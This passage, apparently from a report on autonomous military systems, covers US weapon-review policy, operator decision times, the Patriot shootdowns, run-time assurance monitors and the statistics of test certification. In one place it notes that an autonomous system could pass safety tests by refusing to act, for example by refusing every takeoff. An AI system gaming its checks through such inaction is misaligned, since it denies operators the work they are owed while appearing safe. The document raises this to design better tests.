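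A weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures take it outside its earlier approval. If the armed patrol aircraft were approved to attack one type of boat, a software update that added a second type would probably need another review.

Four groups of weapons are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
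- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and select only equipment as targets
- operator-supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles, and select only equipment as targets
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for other weapons at the request of any of the officials who conduct it. The exemptions and the waiver cover only the review, so the requirements for testing and human judgment still apply.

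Outsiders can't easily tell how strictly the Pentagon applies these rules. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the update, explained in Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review.

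According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), GAO surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including weapons and tools that identify targets. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Some of the projects were in early stages, and ten is too few to generalise from. But if one of the three projects with uncertain monitoring were an autonomous weapon that needed senior review, somebody would have to settle that question before the weapon was fielded.

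### Why a few seconds to object may not be enough

Suppose the armed aircraft selects a boat as its target and fires after ten seconds unless the operator objects. The link delay takes two seconds, which leaves the operator eight. The reaction budget for avoiding other aircraft allowed 15 seconds for the operator to decide, and a decision to kill should not take less. The aircraft would therefore fire before even an attentive operator had decided.

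In the queueing model, an operator with five aircraft takes more than eight seconds to start looking at 37 percent of requests. For the operator to look at 95 percent of requests in time, the aircraft would have to wait about five and a half minutes before firing, plus the time needed for the decision. A navy could avoid the queue by assigning one person to each attack and giving the other four aircraft to a colleague.

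More time doesn't help if the operator accepts whatever the aircraft proposes. The legal class is also a poor measure of how much judgment the operator exercises. A design is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review if the operator approves each proposal, even after only a two-second glance. Giving an attentive operator two minutes to object makes the design autonomous, so it does need senior review, although it may involve far more human judgment.

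A better measure is the share of wrong proposals that operators reject in the time available. If the aircraft proposes the wrong boat 5 percent of the time and operators catch 90 percent of these errors, 0.5 percent of proposals lead to a wrongful attack. If operators catch only 20 percent, the figure rises to 4 percent, so they add little protection.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American ground-based air defence system that tracks and classifies objects in the air. It can fire automatically or on its crew's command. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. On 23 March they hit a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and on 2 April they hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

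According to the findings of a British board of inquiry, published by the Ministry of Defence in 2004, the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They tried to query the aircraft's identification transponder, got no reply, and fired in self-defence.

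The board found that the computer's criteria for such missiles were too broad for the threat from Iraq. The crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system. Their battery also lacked communications equipment that would have given them a wider picture of the airspace. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

In the second case, the US investigation found that the Patriot system had mistaken the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile.

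A Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that Patriot had operated largely automatically, which suited heavy missile attacks. But in the 2003 Iraq war, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Iraq made only nine ballistic missile attacks. If the system had mistaken just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. The task force recommended more operator involvement and control.

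A person decided to fire at the Tornado, so a rule that merely required a human decision would not have saved it. The crew had 60 seconds, compared with 15 in the patrol example. But they had no information independent of the computer's classification, and their training didn't encourage them to doubt it. Waiting would also have been dangerous, because if the target had been a real missile, it could have killed them. With so little time, supervision can work only if people have decided beforehand what evidence the crew needs and when holding fire is worth the risk.

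Friendly fire is still a concern. In a June 2026 letter to the Pentagon, US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how an updated directive would prevent autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from attacking American troops. He also warned that the United States could lose access to foreign bases and airspace if incidents occur.

### What changed in 2026

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine but did not announce it. According to a report by Bloomberg News, which reviewed the document, and republished by NDTV, the doctrine describes current systems as ones in which a human initiates actions, and predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems.

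The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them. Commanders remain responsible for following the laws of war, whatever tools they use.

A Pentagon official replied to Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This description of current practice can be accurate alongside the doctrine, which describes a possible future, but it doesn't rule that future out. The directive would class a weapon that chose and attacked targets under human monitoring as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, which it already allows. The reply also covers only AI, but a weapon can meet the directive's definition using simple software without AI.

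On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The new text must respect the chain of command and fit a policy of faster AI adoption. The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as people's ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action as needed. An operator can correct the patrol aircraft's route but can't call back most missiles after launch. The memorandum doesn't redefine autonomous weapons or require a human to select each target.

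The 90 days ended on 3 September. In mid-August, the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still dated 3000.09 to January 2023. (The Defense Department has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.) In the week of the deadline, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's AI mandate* still described the update as yet to be done. No successor appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is the one to use for now, though it is worth checking the list again before writing a contract.

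The Pentagon is preparing to use more of these systems. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, a memorandum of 30 September set out a path to a separate command for autonomous warfare by October 2027, with an emphasis on rapid testing and fielding.

### The argument from speed and jammed links

The military case for letting weapons choose targets is that people may be too slow or out of contact. This case is strongest for defence against a massed attack. Suppose eight missiles fly towards a ship at 300 metres per second. The ship detects them at 20 kilometres and must fire before they come within five kilometres, which leaves 50 seconds. An operator who needs 15 seconds for each decision can deal with three of the eight. The directive already exempts such supervised defences from senior review.

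In the patrol example, speed is a weaker argument for letting the aircraft attack boats without waiting for a person to decide. A boat moving at 15 metres per second travels only 750 metres in 50 seconds, so the aircraft can usually keep it in view while a person decides.

Jamming is a bigger problem for attacks. If every attack requires an operator's approval, an enemy can prevent the aircraft from attacking by jamming the link. One solution is for the operator to select the target before the aircraft loses contact, which keeps the weapon semi-autonomous. This works well for a bridge or a moored ship but badly for vehicles that scatter, as in Tan's example. In that case, the choice is between losing the opportunity to attack and letting the weapon select its own targets.

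People also dispute whether a weapon can do that reliably. NDTV reports that the AI company Anthropic, which supplied tools for the Pentagon's classified networks, came into conflict with the Pentagon partly because Anthropic considered the technology not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

### The dispute over the definitions

Tan would keep the directive's definitions but clarify them. Tan would have the Pentagon explain how narrowly it defines a "specific target group" and cover AI systems that plan and advise on attacks before anyone aims a weapon.

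*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes changing the definition so that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike counts as a weapon system in its own right. For example, software ashore might choose a boat and send its position to the patrol aircraft as an order. A reviewer who examined only the aircraft would find that it attacked just the target it received, even though no person had selected it. Treating the control station as part of the unmanned system solves this problem for a single aircraft, so the CSIS proposal would matter most for software that serves many different weapons.

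Human Rights Watch (2023) called the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns about autonomous weapons, and noted that it revised the 2012 policy without radically changing it. The criticism is persuasive because senior officials can approve any type of autonomous weapon that meets the directive's conditions, and clearer definitions would not change that.

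Campaigners want to require "meaningful human control", which they consider stronger than "appropriate levels of human judgment". But Tan finds both phrases ambiguous. Either could permit the two-second glance unless the rule also specified what the person must know, how long they have to answer, and what happens if they don't.

Governments have had similar trouble agreeing on definitions. According to Tan, the states party to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons took up autonomous weapons at a meeting in 2013. A group of government experts began work on the subject in 2016 and was still discussing draft text, including definitions, in 2025. The UN hoped for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. Tan wrote in July 2026 that governments had made modest progress but had not reached the main goals, partly because they disagreed about how to define such weapons.

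### A requirement for the armed aircraft

A navy doesn't have to wait for an international agreement to write a stricter requirement of its own. For attacks on boats, it might read as follows, with illustrative numbers:

*The aircraft fires only at a vessel that the operator has selected individually within the past 60 seconds, and only from within five kilometres. Before approving an attack, the operator has at least 30 seconds to examine live images of the vessel and everything within a kilometre of it. A colleague supervises the other four aircraft during this time. If the operator does not answer, the link fails or the aircraft loses sight of the vessel, the aircraft holds fire. In trials with realistic errors, operators reject at least 95 percent of wrong proposals.*

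A missile fired from five kilometres arrives within 20 seconds, during which the boat can move at most 300 metres. This requirement lets an enemy prevent an attack by jamming the link. If the navy finds that unacceptable, it can ask for an autonomous mode, but the aircraft would then need senior review even if its operators never used that mode.

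## Turning the definition into a design

So far, each requirement for the unarmed patrol aircraft has covered one criterion or one decision. The finished aircraft has to meet all of them together, from launch to landing. Some requirements that look reasonable alone are incompatible, so it helps to combine them in a fixed order.

### The design procedure

1. List the functions in each phase of the mission. For the patrol aircraft, the phases are launch, transit, search, identification and return. Penney, Olsen and Deptula (2022), in *Beyond Pixie Dust*, sort an unmanned aircraft's functions into core ones (flying and navigating), mission ones (such as managing sensors) and teaming ones (working with other aircraft). Checking each phase against these groups makes it harder to forget a function.
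2. Set the four values described earlier for each function: operator time, permitted departure, reaction and human decisions. Penney and colleagues instead give each function one of five levels of autonomy, which a test engineer can't convert into minutes, metres or seconds.
3. Look for conflicts among the values, both within a phase and between phases.
4. Assign each function to the vehicle, the control station or a person. Work that must continue without the link, or finish before an operator could answer, belongs on the vehicle. The station suits work that needs information about the whole fleet, such as combining five requests about the same fog bank. People keep the decisions that law or command reserves for them. For each function that goes to a machine, Penney and colleagues would have engineers ask what it must accomplish, what hardware and software it needs, and what data. The last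 question is easy to neglect. Software that identifies small boats needs images of them in the weather the aircraft will meet.
5. Write each value as a requirement that someone can test. Defense-Aerospace's *Solicitation Calls for Scalable USVs Ready for Mass Production in 18 Months* describes a US Navy request for unmanned vessels that can follow the collision rules in poor visibility and continue their mission after losing the control link. "Continue the mission" still needs a time limit, an area and a list of decisions the vessel may not make alone.

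If an assignment changes one of the values, the team has to check for conflicts again.

### The requirements for the patrol aircraft

This table applies to five aircraft under one operator. Most of its figures come from the earlier calculations, but those for launch and landing are illustrative.

| Phase | Who does the work | Operator time | Permitted departure | Notice and react | Human decision and default |
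|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Launch pilot at the base | 2 minutes per handover, at most two handovers an hour | None from the prepared route | Engine, sensor and link faults before takeoff | Launch pilot approves takeoff. No answer: stay on the ground |
| Transit | Aircraft | 6 minutes an hour per aircraft for all navigation | 2 km to either side, 5 minutes per leg, never into the firing range | Confirm 99% of other aircraft before they come within 2 km; confirm and avoid in 12.5 seconds | Operator approves wider detours within 60 seconds. No answer: circle inside the limit |
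| Search | Aircraft | Part of the 6 minutes | Legs in any order, inside the search area | Boats of 5 metres or more; if visibility drops below 5 km, head for clear air at once | Duty officer approves breaking off the patrol. No answer: keep searching |
| Identification | Aircraft for clear cases, operator for the rest | 4 requests an hour from the whole fleet, 2 minutes each | Circle a boat for up to 5 minutes | Ask if its own chance of error is above 3% | Operator opens the request within 3 minutes. No answer: mark the boat "unidentified" and move on |
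| Return | Aircraft, then launch pilot | Part of the 6 minutes | Any permitted route that leaves 45 minutes of fuel | After 60 seconds without a link, circle at an approved point, then return | Launch pilot approves landing. No answer for 20 minutes: land automatically |

Several of these entries result from conflicts. If the operator flew each launch by hand for ten minutes, one or two calls from the four aircraft already on patrol would go unanswered. A separate launch pilot avoids this, but handing the aircraft over still takes some of the operator's time. Navigation and identification use 38 minutes an hour, and the 70 percent workload limit is 42 minutes, which leaves four minutes, enough for two handovers.

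The plan also leaves no time for circling boats to identify them, because the patrol's 48 ten-minute legs fill all eight hours. At 0.8 identification requests an hour, each aircraft would circle about six boats per patrol, for up to half an hour altogether. The planners have to drop three legs or add half an hour of fuel. They should also count circling separately from the five minutes allowed per leg, since circling a single boat could otherwise use up all the time set aside for avoiding a storm.

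Avoiding another aircraft can conflict with staying out of the firing range. When the patrol aircraft turns 49 degrees away from an intruder and then back to its original heading, it moves 300 metres sideways. A strong crosswind could add more than 200 metres. The route should therefore stay at least a kilometre from the range.

### Going from five aircraft to ten

Suppose the buyer now wants the same operator to supervise ten aircraft. Supervising that many raises the average wait from about one minute to four, as calculated earlier, and the share of requests still unopened after three minutes rises from 13 to 48 percent.

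Ten aircraft would make 64 identification requests in eight hours, and about 30 would expire. With five aircraft, about four of 32 would expire. With ten, the default action would be almost as common as an answer, and if 9 percent of the requests concerned a boat that mattered, as in the earlier false-alarm example, the default would apply to nearly three such boats per patrol.

| Design | Average wait | Requests that expire | Operator busy |
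|---|---|---|---|
| Five aircraft, one operator | 1.0 minute | 13% | 48% |
| Ten aircraft, one operator | 4.0 minutes | 48% | 83% |
| Ten aircraft, two operators sharing | 0.4 minutes | 4% | 49% each |
| Ten aircraft, half as many calls from each | 1.5 minutes | 19% | 51% |
| Ten aircraft, six-minute deadline | 4.0 minutes | 26% | 83% |

These figures are optimistic because the model includes only navigation calls. With one operator, adding the identification requests raises the average wait to 1.3 minutes for five aircraft and 5.4 minutes for ten.

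A second operator shortens the wait most, but two people for ten aircraft is the same ratio as one for five, so the buyer saves no operators.

Halving the number of calls would work nearly as well and require no extra staff. Engineers could improve the route planner or let the aircraft fly farther from its planned route, so that fewer storms require a call. But a corridor wide enough for the storm detour described earlier would take up three times as much airspace as the present one.

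Longer deadlines are less useful. The deadline would have to be about nine minutes to bring the share of expired requests back to 13 percent. The aircraft could then spend 11 minutes circling one boat, including the time for the answer, and the operator would be as busy as before.

A safer default action reduces the harm when a request expires. Marking a boat "unidentified" and moving on could abandon someone in distress. Instead, the aircraft could keep the request pending, save its images, fly the next leg and then come back. It would return about 13 minutes after sending the request, by which time the operator would have opened 95 percent of requests. A boat drifting at one metre per second would have moved less than 800 metres.

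The buyer should adopt this default even for five aircraft, because it has little downside. For ten, the design also needs fewer calls or a second operator, because with the default alone navigation calls would still wait four minutes and the operator would be busy 83 percent of the time.

### The parts of the design

The table leads to a design with six main parts, besides the flight controller that keeps the aircraft stable and on its commanded path.

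- Perception software turns sensor data into tracks of boats, aircraft and weather, with an estimate of how reliable each one is.
- The planner proposes routes and search patterns.
- The mission manager holds the approved plan, the permitted departures and the list of decisions reserved for people. It checks each proposal and either accepts it or sends a request.
- The run-time assurance monitor is a simple, trusted program that checks the resulting commands and overrides them if the aircraft is about to break a safety limit.
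- The operator station displays requests and sends back the answers.
- The log records what each part knew, proposed and did, and when.

Suppose perception detects a small boat and estimates a 10 percent chance that it has misidentified it. Because this exceeds the 3 percent threshold, the mission manager sends the operator a request, while the planner proposes a circle around the boat. The manager checks that the circle stays inside the search area and leaves enough fuel. The monitor then checks whether the commands risk entering the firing range. If the operator doesn't open the request within three minutes, the manager carries out the default action.

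The planner and the mission manager should be separate, so that engineers can replace the planner without letting the new one widen its own limits. Olson's Navy briefing shows a similar layered arrangement, with services for sensors, navigation and vehicle health at the bottom, managers for navigation, payload and communications above them, and a "mission commander" at the top.

### Run-time assurance, step by step

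It is hard to test a complex planner in every situation it might meet. Run-time assurance makes the problem smaller by having a separate monitor enforce a few limits, whatever the planner does. The monitor repeats these steps many times a second:

1. Estimate the aircraft's position and motion, and locate the hazard.
2. Predict where the aircraft will go if the planner stays in control until the next check and a recovery manoeuvre begins then.
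3. If that recovery would still succeed, leave the planner in control.
4. If it would fail, start the recovery now.
5. When the aircraft is safe, return control and record the event.

The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS), mentioned earlier because it takes control at the last possible instant, works on this principle, with a human pilot in place of the planner. It relies on satellite positioning and a digital terrain database, according to AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that developed it with Lockheed Martin. Defence Blog notes that it needs no action from the pilot, who may be unconscious.

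Acting at the last instant matters because fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose. A monitor that intervened too early would interrupt normal manoeuvres and give pilots a reason to switch it off.

In one case that Fighter Sweep describes, a student pilot lost consciousness and the F-16 dived from about 17,000 feet. Auto GCAS began its recovery at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. The incident took just under 30 seconds from loss of control to full recovery.

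In tests that ended in autumn 2010, the U.S. Air Force recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. Even if the tests were independent and representative of real flying, this result would be compatible with a failure rate as high as about one in 560 attempts.

The Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014, and it saved two pilots within four months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Lockheed Martin later counted ten pilots and nine aircraft saved, according to Defence Blog. Before the system entered service, DefenceTalk reported a forecast that it would save ten people and 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining life, so it had already matched the forecast for lives. These rescues are strong evidence that such a monitor can work, but they don't show how often it intervened unnecessarily or failed to act. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes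 nearly three decades of research behind the system.

The same method could keep the patrol aircraft out of the firing range. Suppose the aircraft is flying straight towards the range with a tailwind of 15 metres per second. It needs two seconds to roll into its bank and 14 to turn through 90 degrees. In those 16 seconds it would get 541 metres closer in still air, and the wind adds about 240. A monitor that checks ten times a second therefore has to take over about 790 metres from the boundary. If the aircraft has lost satellite positioning and its position could be wrong by 300 metres, the distance becomes 1.1 kilometres.

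### What a monitor cannot prevent

A monitor protects only against the hazards its engineers built it to handle. Auto GCAS prevents collisions with the ground, but avoiding other aircraft takes a separate system. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that an Air Force test squadron was working to integrate the two. They need to be integrated because their responses can conflict. For example, one might command a climb to avoid a hill while the other commands a descent to pass below an aircraft. Engineers have to decide beforehand which system has priority, or find a turn that avoids both hazards.

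A monitor can also fail because its information is wrong. A system that depends on satellite positioning and stored terrain data could miss a new radio mast, or miscalculate its distance from a hill if the position is wrong. If the patrol aircraft's planner and monitor used the same faulty position, both could place the aircraft outside the firing range when it was inside. The monitor should have its own source of position, or at least a check that doesn't depend on the planner's.

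The recovery also has to be possible. A monitor can't turn an aircraft whose controls have jammed or climb with an engine that has stopped. It may also run out of safe manoeuvres if several hazards approach at once, as happened to the threat-avoiding pilot in the Georgia Tech experiment.

Most importantly for the patrol, a decision can be poor even if it stays within every safety limit. The aircraft could mistake a sinking boat for a fishing boat, or spend eight hours searching the wrong area, without coming near the firing range. The design relies on perception, the planner and requests to the operator to prevent such errors.

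### What shared interfaces add

If each supplier designs its own connections between these parts, changing one part may require rebuilding the others. Shared interfaces standardize the messages the parts exchange, so a buyer can replace a planner and keep the aircraft.

The US Navy's Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture (UMAA) does this for surface and undersea vehicles. *PEO USC Science and Technology Directorate Portfolio and UMAA Overview* (Wilhelm, 2023) reports that the Navy had been developing a separate solution for each combination of vehicle, payload and control system. Five vehicles, four payloads and three control systems could need 60 such solutions, but would need only 12 connections to a common standard.

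UMAA groups its messages under headings such as mission management, situational awareness and manoeuvre. It covers only what is on board, and a separate Navy project deals with operator control. Wilhelm warns that UMAA is "NOT plug and play", because engineers still have to make the services work together.

Timing is one example of this work. According to the software supplier RTI, UMAA generally doesn't specify message delivery settings, such as reliability. A planner and a perception system could both comply with the standard, and a warning about an intruder could still arrive too late for the 12.5-second response. The buyer's requirement therefore has to set a maximum delay for each message in a reaction budget.

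RTI lists version 6.0 as the latest public release, with about 40 defined components, nine of them public. In the 2025 defence act's *Requirements for the unmanned maritime autonomy architecture*, the U.S. Congress told the Navy to involve industry, publish as much of the standard as possible, and require only the minimum each programme needs. The last instruction is sensible because complying with parts of a standard that a vessel doesn't need adds cost without benefit.

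It is unclear how widely the Navy uses UMAA in 2026. ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos Seeks Foreign Customers for LAVA Autonomy Platform Featured on MUSV Ships* (2026) describes the core autonomy system on the Navy's Sea Hunter and Seahawk vessels as proprietary, though a proprietary system can still use standard messages. In *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels* (2026), Gassler and Trinque told senators about a new marketplace for medium-sized vessels but did not mention UMAA. GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), based on work that ended in March 2025, found that the Navy still largely organised its requirements and purchases by domain and platform. This approach makes it harder to share technology between vessels, even with a common interface. The Navy has since reorganised its office for these systems, partly to correct fragmented requirements.

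The Air Force has gone further with its Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) for collaborative combat aircraft, which are uncrewed jets that fly with crewed fighters. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* explains that these aircraft use one set of software for basic flying, such as taking off, holding a path and landing, and another for the mission. According to Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, engineers can update the mission software without changing the safety-critical flight software. Anduril's YFQ-44A has switched mid-flight from Shield AI's mission software to Anduril's own.

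In June 2026, the U.S. Air Force awarded six companies production contracts for mission software, separately from the aircraft contracts, according to its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. GovCon Wire reports that the service planned to hold two six-month competitions and choose a main supplier by summer 2027. In late September, a general quoted in Shephard Media's *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones* said the service was getting close to selecting its mission software. In October, an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A broad instructions in flight and the aircraft determined how to carry them out, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*.

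The mid-flight switch shows that two suppliers' software can control the same aircraft through the same interface. It doesn't show that both need the same amount of operator attention or refer the same decisions to the operator. For the patrol aircraft, a shared interface would let the buyer install a planner that sends half as many requests without replacing the aircraft. The limits in the mission manager and monitor could stay the same, but the buyer would have to measure neglect time, interaction time and the rate of requests again before giving one operator ten aircraft.

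## Testing and certifying the system against the definition

A new planner for the patrol aircraft needs new measurements, and using it in shared airspace also requires an authority's approval. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) define certification as an independent body's determination that a system complies with regulations, which they call a legal rather than a scientific assessment. An aircraft could therefore be fully certified and still take too much of its operator's time if no regulation limits that time.

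Who certifies an unmanned system depends on the vehicle. Aviation authorities approve civil drones. In the United States, that authority is the FAA. In the European Union, national authorities authorise most of the riskier operations, and EASA examines the designs that could do the most harm. Armed forces usually approve their own aircraft, under a military regulator where they have one. The state where a ship is registered certifies it, often through a classification society such as DNV.

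### A claim, a test and a pass mark

To test the patrol aircraft against the definition, the buyer turns each criterion into a claim that a test could disprove and sets the pass mark before testing begins. The values below come from the requirements already set for five aircraft under one operator.

| Criterion | Claim | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator attention | Navigation and identification take no more than 38 minutes of the operator's hour | Twelve operators each work a full eight-hour patrol | 95% confidence that the average is below 38 minutes |
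| Keeping to the plan | If something blocks the route, the aircraft stays within its limits or gets permission at least 99% of the time | Flights with storms, fog and closed areas, with software checking the position log | 299 blocked routes in a row without a breach |
| Noticing and reacting | The aircraft confirms at least 99% of other aircraft before they come within 2 km, and passes them at 150 m or more | Staged encounters | 299 successes in a row, and 30 patrols without an unnecessary turn |
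| Referring decisions | The aircraft asks in at least 99% of the cases where it should | Scenarios in which it should ask, mixed with others in which it should not | 299 successes in a row, with no more than four identification requests an hour |

In the workload trial, suppose the 12 operators spend an average of 33 minutes an hour on the aircraft, with a standard deviation of six minutes. The upper limit for the true average, at 95 percent confidence, is 33 + 1.796 × 6/√12 = 36.1 minutes. This is below the threshold of 38, so the design passes. With an average of 35.5 minutes, the upper limit would be 38.6 and the design would fail, even though the average was below 38. The number of operators matters more than the number of hours, because a slow operator is likely to be slow all day.

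The trial should also include the late, unannounced problem described earlier, which checks whether an operator responds correctly after a long quiet period. Each operator can be tested fairly only once, because the problem is no longer a surprise the second time. If all 12 operators respond correctly, the tester can be 95 percent confident only that at least 78 percent of operators would. Raising that 78 percent to 95 percent would take 59 operators, all responding correctly. That is probably too many for most projects, so the buyer may have to accept weaker evidence on this point.

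A position log is easy to check but can be misleading. An aircraft that flies 30 patrols in clear weather may never have a reason to leave its track, so its perfect record is weak evidence of what the aircraft can handle. The tester should count blocked routes instead of flying hours.

In staged encounters, a crewed aircraft can act as the intruder and fly past at a safe difference in height while the software treats both aircraft as if they were at the same height. A camera may detect an intruder more easily against the sky, so in some encounters the intruder must fly below the horizon, where it appears against the water. Its size, speed and direction must also vary within the limits of the requirement. At ten minutes each, 299 encounters take about 50 flying hours.

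For each scenario that tests whether the aircraft asks its operator, testers need to agree on the correct answer beforehand. If the aircraft would have to leave its search area or its approved weather, the written limits determine the answer. If it depends on whether the aircraft is confident enough, testers also have to check separately how well its confidence estimates are calibrated. Some scenarios should be ones where the aircraft shouldn't ask, because otherwise an aircraft that asked about everything would get all 299 right. In others, the operator should leave the request unanswered, to test whether the aircraft carries out its default action.

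All these tests would favour an aircraft that stayed on the ground. Fisher and colleagues describe the same problem with an automated air traffic control system, which could keep the sky free of conflicts by refusing every takeoff. They want regulators to specify how busy the system must be. The buyer could require the patrol aircraft to complete at least 45 legs per patrol during the tests.

### How much evidence is enough

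Some failures are so serious that they must be very rare. Suppose the buyer wants less than one crash per 10,000 flying hours. If crashes happen at random at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of none in T hours is

P = e^(−λT).

The usual standard is 95 percent confidence, which means an aircraft with a crash rate at the limit would have only a 5 percent chance of passing. Setting P to 0.05 gives T = ln 20/λ, or about 3/λ. With λ = 1/10,000, the aircraft must fly about 30,000 hours without a crash. Five patrol aircraft that each fly eight hours a day would together take just over two years to fly that many hours.

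The calculation for separate decisions is similar. If the aircraft asks in 99 percent of the cases where it should, its chance of getting n such cases in a row right is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5 percent at n = 299.

A test that allows no failures also rejects many good aircraft. The table shows how many hours the test needs if the buyer allows one or two crashes, and how likely an aircraft ten times safer than required is to pass.

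| Crashes allowed | Hours needed | Time with five aircraft | Chance that the safer aircraft passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 2.1 years | 74% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 3.2 years | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 4.3 years | 97% |

The buyer has to choose the row before the test starts. If the buyer planned for 30,000 hours and extended the test only after a crash, a bad aircraft would get a second chance to pass. Allowing one miss in the asking test raises the number of scenarios required from 299 to 473.

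Repeated attempts also weaken the result. An aircraft that asks exactly 99 percent of the time has a 5 percent chance of passing a test of 299 new scenarios. If the supplier may try five times, each with new scenarios and small changes that make no difference, the chance of passing at least once is 22 percent. If the scenarios stay the same, the supplier can also tune the software to them. The buyer should keep some scenarios secret and count every attempt.

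The scenarios must differ substantially, because 299 versions of the same storm are closer to one test than to 299. They must also cover each ground for asking. If about 100 scenarios test each of the three grounds (authority, confidence and operating conditions), a perfect score shows only that the aircraft asks at least 97 percent of the time in each group. Showing 99 percent for every group takes 299 scenarios per group, or 897 in total.

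### What simulation, proof and service records add

Simulation is the obvious way to get more evidence. A hundred computers, each running at ten times real time, could simulate 30,000 hours of patrol in 30 hours. Testers could also simulate collisions and engine failures that they would never stage with a real aircraft.

Simulated hours are evidence only about the simulator's version of the aircraft and its surroundings. If the simulator doesn't model ice on the camera lens, a million simulated hours won't reveal what ice does. Testers can partly check the simulator's accuracy by flying some encounters both in simulation and with the real aircraft. Suppose the simulated camera first detects an intruder at three kilometres on average, but the real one does so at 2.6. At a closing speed of 120 metres per second, the real aircraft has 3.3 seconds less warning, which is most of the four seconds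 it needs to confirm a track.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report on a 2024 workshop, describes a gap of this kind in a robot designed to grasp space debris. Engineers wrote 20 requirements for it, on matters such as choosing a grasping point and avoiding collisions. They checked these by proof and by monitoring the robot while it ran, in simulation and on a physical test rig. Some requirements that seemed satisfactory in simulation ran into hardware limitations. The monitors did detect faults the engineers had deliberately introduced.

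Formal proof, or formal verification, uses mathematics to show that a property holds in every state of a model. It suits the patrol aircraft's mission manager because the manager applies written rules. If its decisions depended on ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the link works and whether permission has expired, there would be 1,024 combinations. A computer could check them all and show, more convincingly than any number of flights, that none lets the manager accept a route through the firing range.

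But the proof depends on its assumptions. Even if the manager rejects every route through the range, the aircraft might still enter it because its position estimate was wrong or the wind was stronger than the model allowed for. Proof is also harder for software that recognises boats, because engineers can't easily describe mathematically what a boat looks like. Researchers have made some progress with learned software. In another project that Farrell and colleagues describe, engineers verified neural networks that interpret sonar images for a pipe-following underwater vehicle, along with parts of the complete control loop.

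Service records come from real weather, operators and traffic, and a fleet can accumulate hours faster than a test programme. But those hours are evidence only for similar conditions and software, so hours flown with an older planner may be weak evidence for a new one. A record may also omit failures that an alert operator prevented.

These kinds of evidence are most useful when each is used to check the others. Farrell and colleagues describe an industrial robot that hands table legs to a person and must check the person's gaze, hand position and hand pressure before letting go. Its engineers combined formal verification with simulation-based testing and other methods. For the patrol aircraft, engineers could use simulation to find the hardest encounters, flight tests to check the simulator's results for those encounters, and proof for the few rules the aircraft must never break.

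### The US rule for flights beyond sight

According to GAO, the FAA's Part 107 rules require the US operator of a small drone to keep it in sight, watch for other traffic and yield to all other aircraft. The FAA can waive the line-of-sight rule if the operator shows how the drone will detect and avoid other aircraft.

In August 2025 the FAA proposed a new Part 108 for routine flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). By law, it must issue the final rule by 7 December 2026. According to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, the White House office that reviews federal rules had held the text since 10 July and was still reviewing it on 3 December. The FAA had not published a final rule by 5 December. The details below come from the proposal, which the FAA may have changed.

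The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* limits these flights to 400 feet (122 metres) above the ground and to aircraft weighing up to 1,320 pounds (599 kilograms), including their load. The patrol aircraft would therefore have to fly lower than the 500 metres its search task allowed.

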